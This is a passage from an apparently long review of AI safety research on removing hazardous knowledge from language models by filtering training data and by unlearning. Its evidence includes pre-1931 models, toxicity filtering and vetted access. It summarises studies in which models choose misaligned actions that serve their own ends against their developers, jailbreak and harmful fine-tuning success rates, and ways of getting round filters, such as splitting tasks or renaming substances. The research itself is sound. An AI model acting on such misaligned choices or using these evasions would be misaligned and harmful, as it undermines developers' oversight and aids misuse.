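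Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, ran the test on larger, more recent models and on facts the models already knew. For each model, they chose 100 relationships between Harry Potter characters. One example is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which can be deduced from their having the same parents. They compared three approaches. The first unlearned only the target facts, and the second also unlearned every supporting fact that a search had found. The third looked for the set of supporting facts with the lowest total weight that would block every known way of deducing the target, giving a fact more weight if the model was more confident of it.

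The table gives results for one of the five unlearning methods tried. A score of 1 in the first column of figures means every tested route to the target was broken. The second column of figures shows the share of neighbouring facts on which the model's answers stayed the same.

| Model | Facts unlearned | Routes broken | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.56 | 0.95 |
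| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all known supports | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and cheapest cut | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets only | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and all known supports | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and cheapest cut | 0.58 | 0.84 |

The minimum cut is an improvement, especially on Qwen. On Gemma it still left many routes open, partly because the search found only 1,376 valid routes, while a reference map of the novels' characters contained 2,794 that were also in the model. The method also worked less well as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score for broken routes fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200, and a field like virology contains far more than 200 facts. These scores also come from multiple-choice questions, which can miss knowledge that is still in the weights.

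### Models trained only on old text

Text from before a certain date offers a more natural test, because it lacks all later discoveries, which people went on to make from what was known at the time. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

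There seems to be no clear case so far of a model trained only on old text making a major discovery that came after its training data. Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, and tested whether models of this kind could learn to program. They put some examples of Python code in the prompt, gave each model 100 attempts at every problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The models trained on old text did far worse than matching models trained on the modern web, though they improved slowly with size.

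All the correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example in the prompt. In one case, the prompt included a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some grasp of inverse functions, but working out what a computer is would take much more.

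Even modest claims about these models need checking, because later text easily gets into the training data. Books can carry the wrong date, and old ones can come with a modern introduction and footnotes. Levine and colleagues describe models like talkie as free of contamination by construction, but report in the same post that their filter was imperfect. An earlier version of talkie knew about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and the 13-billion-parameter version knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues mention another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

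Fine-tuning can also introduce what was left out. Levine and colleagues had Claude grade talkie's replies, and after this training one version of the model wrote in the list format of modern web articles.

A model can also contain leaked knowledge that shows up in only some of its answers. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers describe a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railways. Someone who saw only those answers might conclude that the filter had worked.

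Measuring a model's surprise (its loss per byte) on short descriptions of events gives a broader check than asking it questions. Luo and colleagues found that surprise was higher for events after the cutoff date in models trained on old text, but stayed comparatively flat over time in a modern Llama model. Levine and colleagues found that talkie's surprise rose after 1930, most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The slower rise at first might mean that the model can predict the near future, but text from the 1930s and 1940s leaking into its training data would have the same effect.

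GPT-1900, which has 3.29 billion parameters, comes closest to the test Hassabis described. Its developer used reinforcement learning to train some versions to reason about observations that 19th-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports a score of 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation and points to a later version that scored higher.

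This isn't good evidence of independent discovery, because the training directs the model to anomalies that someone chose knowing where they had led. The training data may also have included later physics. Another card from the project, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, discloses that the 22 billion tokens used to train the standard version of GPT-1900 included some text from after 1900. The model that scored 0.58 appears to have started from that version. The developer has since trained a stricter version, and another model, *GPT-1905*, has a cutoff just before Einstein's papers on relativity and the photon.

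All these models are very small by current standards, and there is much less old text than modern text to train on. Their failures are therefore weak evidence of what a much larger model could work out from the same material.

### Discoveries by models that know their field

Much stronger models can work out results that are absent from their training text. In 2026, general-purpose models produced original mathematical proofs and designed proteins that worked in laboratory tests. But these were not tests of omission, because the models had full knowledge of the surrounding mathematics and biology. A developer who filters out virology removes most of the material a model would need to rediscover any part of it. The 2026 results cast more doubt on narrow filters, which remove a few dangerous results and leave the rest of the field intact.

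In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that AI has mastered induction (finding patterns in data) and is quickly mastering deduction (drawing out consequences), but has no mechanism for abduction (coming up with a new hypothesis to explain something). Zahavy's main example of abduction is general relativity, because Einstein had so little data to go on. Even if Zahavy is right, this offers limited reassurance, because a model trying to fill a gap in a well-studied science would rarely need an idea as original as general relativity, and deduction or informed guesswork might be enough.

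Guessing has its own difficulty, which is telling the good guesses from the bad ones. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) treats a discovery as a true statement missing from the training text. It estimates how much is missing with the Good–Turing method, which statisticians use to judge how many species a survey has overlooked:

share not yet seen ≈ items seen exactly once / all observations.

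The paper places discoveries on a small frontier of plausible conjectures, beyond which most statements are false. Some conjectures on the frontier are false too, so a model that proposes them will produce hallucinations along with discoveries. In mathematics, a proof checker can separate the two. But checking a model's guess at a missing step in a laboratory procedure usually requires an experiment, so withholding the step can still force an attacker to spend time and money, even if the model sometimes guesses it.

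A human example is the Nth Country Experiment, which the Livermore laboratory in California ran in the 1960s to find out whether a country without access to nuclear secrets could design a nuclear weapon. The laboratory asked a few young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience to design one using only public information. After about three years, they had produced a design that the laboratory considered credible.

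Keeping the design secret had therefore not stopped capable people with a general education in physics from working it out. They also had the advantage of knowing from the start that such a weapon could work. Most systems with a narrow gap in their knowledge would start with a similar advantage, since it is hard to remove every sign that something exists. But the experiment ended with a design on paper, and a country would still have needed the materials and industry to build the weapon.

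### Supplying what was removed

Models usually work out omitted information more easily when the relevant facts are supplied at run time than when they have to infer it from their training. Hu and colleagues' model scored 5 percent, the same as guessing, when it had to infer a birth year from two facts in its training, and 100 percent when the same two facts were in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test gave a similar result for biology knowledge that had been filtered out of the training data.

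Models use long or messy material less reliably. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether leading models can learn what they need for a task from the documents supplied with it. The models often met explicit requirements, such as the format of an answer, but ignored or misapplied other information when the task called for deeper reasoning. In *CL-bench Life* (2026), which uses fragmented records from everyday life, models tended to rely on obvious cues and miss unstated connections. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could not fully solve tasks that required inferring a hidden structure from the prompt and then using it.

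A user who gives a filtered model many specialist papers may therefore get less help than the open-book test suggests. It would be unwise to count on this weakness lasting, because developers have already replaced most of the models in these studies with better ones, and companies are working hard to improve how well models use such material, which ordinary users need too.

Shumailov and colleagues make the general argument, which they call "ununlearning". Let M be the original model, M′ the model after unlearning, and x a question about the removed subject. Their claim is that an attacker can often find a prompt for which

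M′(prompt + x) ≈ M(x),

so that the altered model answers as if it had never forgotten anything. Even exact unlearning cannot prevent this.

The paper makes this case by argument and example, without experiments. One objection, that an attacker who can explain the missing subject to the model must already understand it, is true only in some cases. It is true of the tiger in the paper's zebra example, where describing the animal supplies nearly everything there is to know about it. But a description can be much shorter than what the model works out from it. In another example, the developer removes every use of the word "bomb", and the user describes a substance with the relevant properties under a different name. The user supplies only the goal, and the model works out the rest from its general knowledge of chemistry, which is too useful to remove.

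Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who remove knowledge from a model still have to filter its inputs and outputs. They expect these filters to be imperfect too, since whether a request is harmful often depends on its context, and an attacker can split a forbidden task into questions that look innocent separately. If the model is trained to refuse certain subjects, a refusal can confirm to a malicious user that a particular recipe is worth pursuing, a problem database censors also have. With an open-weight model, the person supplying the missing text can also switch off the filter.

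## What omission costs in usefulness and behaviour

Filtered models usually do about as well as unfiltered ones on general tests, but these tests can miss losses in subjects they cover little or not at all. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues removed one type of source at a time from a large text collection and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the rest. Removing program code and mathematics, about 19 percent of the text, lowered the average score on 27 question-answering tests by only 0.1 percent, presumably because none of the tests required programming. Removing biomedical papers lowered the average by 1.2 percent, but lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8 percent.

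Filtering can also change how a model behaves. The best evidence comes from experiments with toxic text, such as insults, threats and obscenity, which developers have filtered out for years.

### Removing toxic text

Longpre and colleagues used Perspective API, a program that estimates how toxic a text is, to score the documents in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. For each of five thresholds, they removed the documents that scored above it and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the rest.

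The strictest filter removed 39 percent of the text and reduced the share of harmless prompts that the model answered with something toxic from 41.8 to 19.8 percent. But the filtered model was worse at recognising toxic text after fine-tuning on labelled examples. On one set of hate speech written to fool classifiers, filtering lowered the score from 84.2 to 75.6, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On two other sets, the score fell by less than two points. The model trained with the opposite filter, which removed the least toxic documents, was the best at recognising toxic text but also produced the most of it. The study did not test whether filtering made the models harder to misuse.

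The strictest filter also lowered question-answering scores by 2.7 percent on average. Having less text to learn from, which Longpre and colleagues suggest as a possible cause, can't fully explain the drop. A filter for low-quality writing removed 27 percent of the text and raised the average by 1.2 percent, while a toxicity filter that removed 24 percent lowered it by 2.0 percent. The toxic documents were longer and better written than the others, partly because books contain a lot of swearing and sex, so a toxicity filter discards some good prose. Longpre and colleagues also cite earlier research that found little English from American minority communities, or from countries such as India and Nigeria, in C4 after filtering, a loss that average scores would hardly show.

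These experiments did not cover what happens when developers further train or adjust a model to make it behave well, as nearly all now do. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this by adding toxic text instead of removing it. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, on the same clean text from C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. The share of 4chan posts ranged from 0 to 25 percent of the total.

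The table shows how toxic the models' replies were under different methods of control, on a scale from 0 to 100. Steering means pushing a model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes.

| Method of control | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good replies | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse replies | 38.9 | 27.5 |
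| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic at first but easier to control with every method. The last row overstates this advantage, because strong steering made that model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, and more so than it did the clean model. Weak steering did hardly any damage and still made it less toxic than the clean model was with medium steering. Raising the 4chan share above 10 percent made the steered models more toxic again.

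Li and colleagues' explanation is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has independent directions for, so some of them overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all other concepts j,

where each v is a vector of length 1 that gives a concept's direction. The value is 0 if the concept is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it shares a direction with one of them. In a tiny artificial network, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. A language model that has seen little toxic text may therefore represent toxicity in a direction that overlaps with something unrelated, and steering it away from one will disturb the other. In support of this, probes identified toxic text slightly more accurately in a model trained with 25 percent 4chan than in the clean one.

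The evidence on misuse is weaker. Li and colleagues ran an automated jailbreak on 200 harmful requests against two models, one trained on clean data and one on data that was 10 percent 4chan. Without steering, the jailbreak succeeded about 80 percent of the time against both. With strong steering, it succeeded 46 percent of the time against the clean model and 38.5 percent against the 4chan model. The difference of 15 requests could be chance.

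Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested misuse more directly, using models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5, then compared a model trained on all of it with one trained only on text that scored 0. Both models then learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and at that stage they refused nearly all such requests. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, which should have had nothing to do with safety, the unfiltered model complied with 38.8 percent of harmful requests and the filtered one with 43.8 percent. The comparison does not show whether filtering affected the model's ability to recognise toxic text.

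Rewriting the harmful text worked better than deleting it. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Adding such rewritten text lowered compliance to 33.6 percent. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests lowered it to 25.1 percent, and adding essays on why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20.0 percent.

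Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. But the training material they added also showed the model how to behave, so the improvement is good evidence for teaching refusal early and much weaker evidence that raw toxic text is useful.

### Knowledge and tendencies

These results seem to conflict with the biology experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, in which filtered models stayed well behind an unfiltered one even after long fine-tuning on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the filters remove different things. Scientific knowledge is precise, and a model learns it from a small share of its training documents, so it can't easily get that knowledge elsewhere. A tendency, such as being toxic or going along with harmful requests, doesn't require precise knowledge, since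 a model can be insulting with ordinary words. A model may also need to see examples of a tendency before it can learn to avoid it.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested Maini and colleagues' models. The filtered models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and prompts with a few examples of harmful replies could still get them to produce more. This supports the part of the hypothesis about tendencies, but O'Brien and colleagues present the whole hypothesis as speculation.

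The hypothesis must allow for filtering having some effect on tendencies. The strictest filter in Longpre and colleagues halved the rate of toxic replies to harmless prompts, and Li and colleagues' clean model was the less toxic one until someone tried to control it. But the tendency towards toxicity did not stay low under pressure, and developers could not easily reduce it further.

A later study, which O'Brien co-authored, is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models misbehave partly because they have read so much about AI systems misbehaving. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models, one of them on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI and most stories about evil machines such as HAL 9000. The filter flagged about 9 percent of the pretraining documents. The models then answered thousands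 of questions, each with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning that it served the AI's own ends against its developers' wishes. One question asked whether an AI designing its successor should make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own.

The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time and the filtered model 31 percent, compared with 50 percent for random choice. On a second set of questions, drawn from textbooks, the rates were 40 and 22 percent. Filtering weakened the tendency to choose misaligned actions, at least before any further training.

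Adding text worked much better, as it had for Maini and colleagues. When the researchers left the training text unfiltered and added about 1 percent of artificial documents about AI systems behaving well, the rate fell to 9 percent. It fell to 6 percent on the textbook questions, which none of the artificial documents had been written to match. Average scores across seven general tests dropped by at most four percentage points. The benefit also lasted through ordinary assistant training. After that training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the added documents chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on unfiltered text without them.

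A model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI scored worse than the unfiltered model before assistant training and better afterwards, which resembles Li and colleagues' finding. Tice and colleagues suggest that the extra documents made the bad behaviour easier for later training to target. All these results come from choices between two written answers, so they are weak evidence of what the models would do as agents.

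The hypothesis's claim about knowledge has held up fairly well. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model learned to refuse health questions more readily than an unfiltered one, so ignorance of a subject does not necessarily make a model harder to control. But Casper and colleagues report that filtering out a niche scientific topic did not produce a lasting safeguard, although such knowledge is precise and presumably appears in few documents. Perhaps the model could infer much of the removed material from the text that remained. If so, the safeguard lasts when the knowledge is precise and the model cannot work it out from related subjects, which is a stricter condition than O'Brien and colleagues propose.

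The studies also differ in model size, filters and attacks, any of which might explain part of the contrast. A fairer test would remove a body of facts from one model and a tendency from another of the same design, then run the same attacks on both.

### When attackers and defenders need the same knowledge

Hacking is a skill, rather than a list of facts or a tendency, and defenders need it as much as attackers do. A programmer who wants to fix a flaw has to understand how someone could exploit it, and a model that can't recognise unsafe code may write it. A filter strict enough to stop a model from attacking software would therefore probably make it worse at protecting software. Moonshot's filter avoided much of this loss of ability by keeping general programming data, but it left Kimi K3.1 Pro with most of its hacking ability.

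In biology the overlap is smaller but still considerable. O'Brien and colleagues print a WMDP question about which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. A viral vector is a virus adapted to carry genes, and anyone developing a gene therapy would want to know the answer. On this benchmark, a wrong answer from a filtered model counts as a success, so the score combines the loss to attackers with the loss to gene therapists.

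The same study found no clear loss of general ability, but its two groups of MMLU subjects, ordinary biology and everything outside biology, both left out virology and medical genetics. O'Brien and colleagues excluded these two subjects from the biology group because they overlap with the hazardous material. That is a reasonable way to test whether a filter spares neighbouring subjects, but the general scores therefore don't measure what virologists and geneticists lose. The researchers also warn that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

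The evidence for medicine is that Rathi and Radford's filtered models performed poorly on medical exams and health questions. No developer is proposing to filter out all of medicine, so this shows how much clinicians could lose from a filter that was far too broad, not what they lose from one aimed at weapons. Exam scores are also a poor guide to professional use. A trial that gave working biologists and clinicians filtered and unfiltered models and compared how well they did their jobs would be more informative, but no such trial seems to have been published.

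Omission reduces a model's overall usefulness less when the harmful material is narrow and easy to identify. In AISI's protein experiments, removing all viral proteins hardly affected predictions for other proteins. But the loss falls on a small group of people, which for viruses that infect humans includes researchers who develop vaccines and treatments. A narrow filter may also leave enough related material for a model to work out what was removed, as the result on niche topics suggests. Broadening the filter to prevent this would take useful knowledge away from more people.

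### Separate access for vetted users

One reply to these objections is that legitimate users could get the missing knowledge another way, such as through the database for trusted users that O'Brien and colleagues suggest for hosted models. Filtered models can still use what is in their prompts, a weakness of filtering that would become an advantage here. The company running the model could also record each search and withdraw access from anyone who misused it. But a virologist might get less help this way than from an unfiltered model, because models don't use long or scattered material reliably.

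Rathi and Radford propose offering the filtered model to the public and an unrestricted version to people the developer trusts. The developer could make the unrestricted version by training the filtered model further on the removed material, rather than training a second model from scratch. They expect this further training to be reasonably efficient for the developer but still quite expensive for an attacker. Both would need similar amounts of computing, so the difference would have to come mainly from the developer's better access to the data and greater skill in using it.

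Both proposals depend on the developer keeping control. If a vetted user obtained the unrestricted weights and passed them on, the developer could not get them back, whereas a database can stay on the company's own servers. Neither works well for an open-weight model, whose users may choose it because they don't want to depend on a company's permission. Casper and colleagues count the decentralisation of power among the main benefits of open models, and vetted access gives up some of that benefit.

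Neither paper explains how a developer should decide whom to trust. The easiest evidence to check is a job at a well-known university, hospital or company. Relying on this would favour people at large institutions over students, independent security researchers and scientists in countries the developer knows little about, although affiliation does not guarantee good intentions. The developer may also have commercial reasons to favour some applicants, especially if it competes with the others.

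Developers' judgements about text give some grounds for this concern. Longpre and colleagues cite a study of the quality filter described for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which found that the filter gave higher ratings to a style of language associated with wealthier areas, and that its ratings did not match factual accuracy or literary acclaim. Judging people is a different task, but a vetting system could easily acquire a similar bias. The people it wrongly excluded could not correct it unless someone outside the company heard appeals.

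### Drawing the boundary before training

The developer has to decide what counts as dangerous before training begins. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by adopting WMDP as their target, but they acknowledge that real boundaries usually leave grey areas that people can exploit. Casper and colleagues add that whether a text is harmful often depends on its context. A description of how a toxin acts could help a doctor treat a poisoning or help someone cause one, and a filter can't distinguish these uses from the text alone.

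Even a clear boundary may not match what the developer wants to prevent. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier identifies text about medicine, while the ideal filter would remove text that makes a model better at medicine. Some of that text may not mention medicine at all. They suggest future research on measuring how much each piece of training text contributes to the unwanted ability, but they have not tested this approach.

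Casper and colleagues note that a developer may not discover that a data filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. A safeguard on a hosted model, such as a filter on its replies, takes far less work to change.

Filtering can also miss hazards that nobody has recognised yet. If researchers discover after training that a harmless-looking technique makes a weapon easier to build, a filtered model may already have learned it. The developer could try to make the model unlearn the technique or block questions about it, but only retraining the model without the technique would restore the kind of protection that filtering provides. Modular designs such as GRAM have the same limitation, because the developer has to choose the removable subjects in advance.

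A developer can also filter out too much. Suppose it removes data on a family of viruses, and one of them later causes an epidemic. Vaccine researchers would then need a model that is good at the subject that was filtered out. Adding knowledge is easier than removing it, and AISI's protein models regained most of their ability with a little further training. That suggests filtering too much is easier to reverse than filtering too little, but an attacker who has the weights and the data could restore the knowledge in the same way.

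Later training may not fully make up for what was missing earlier. Longpre and colleagues trained models on web text collected in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022 and tested them on tasks from different years. Models scored lower when the text and the task came from different years, even after fine-tuning on plenty of examples from the task's year. The effect was small, averaging 0.4 points per year of mismatch, but it was larger in the 1.5-billion-parameter model than in the 20-million-parameter one.
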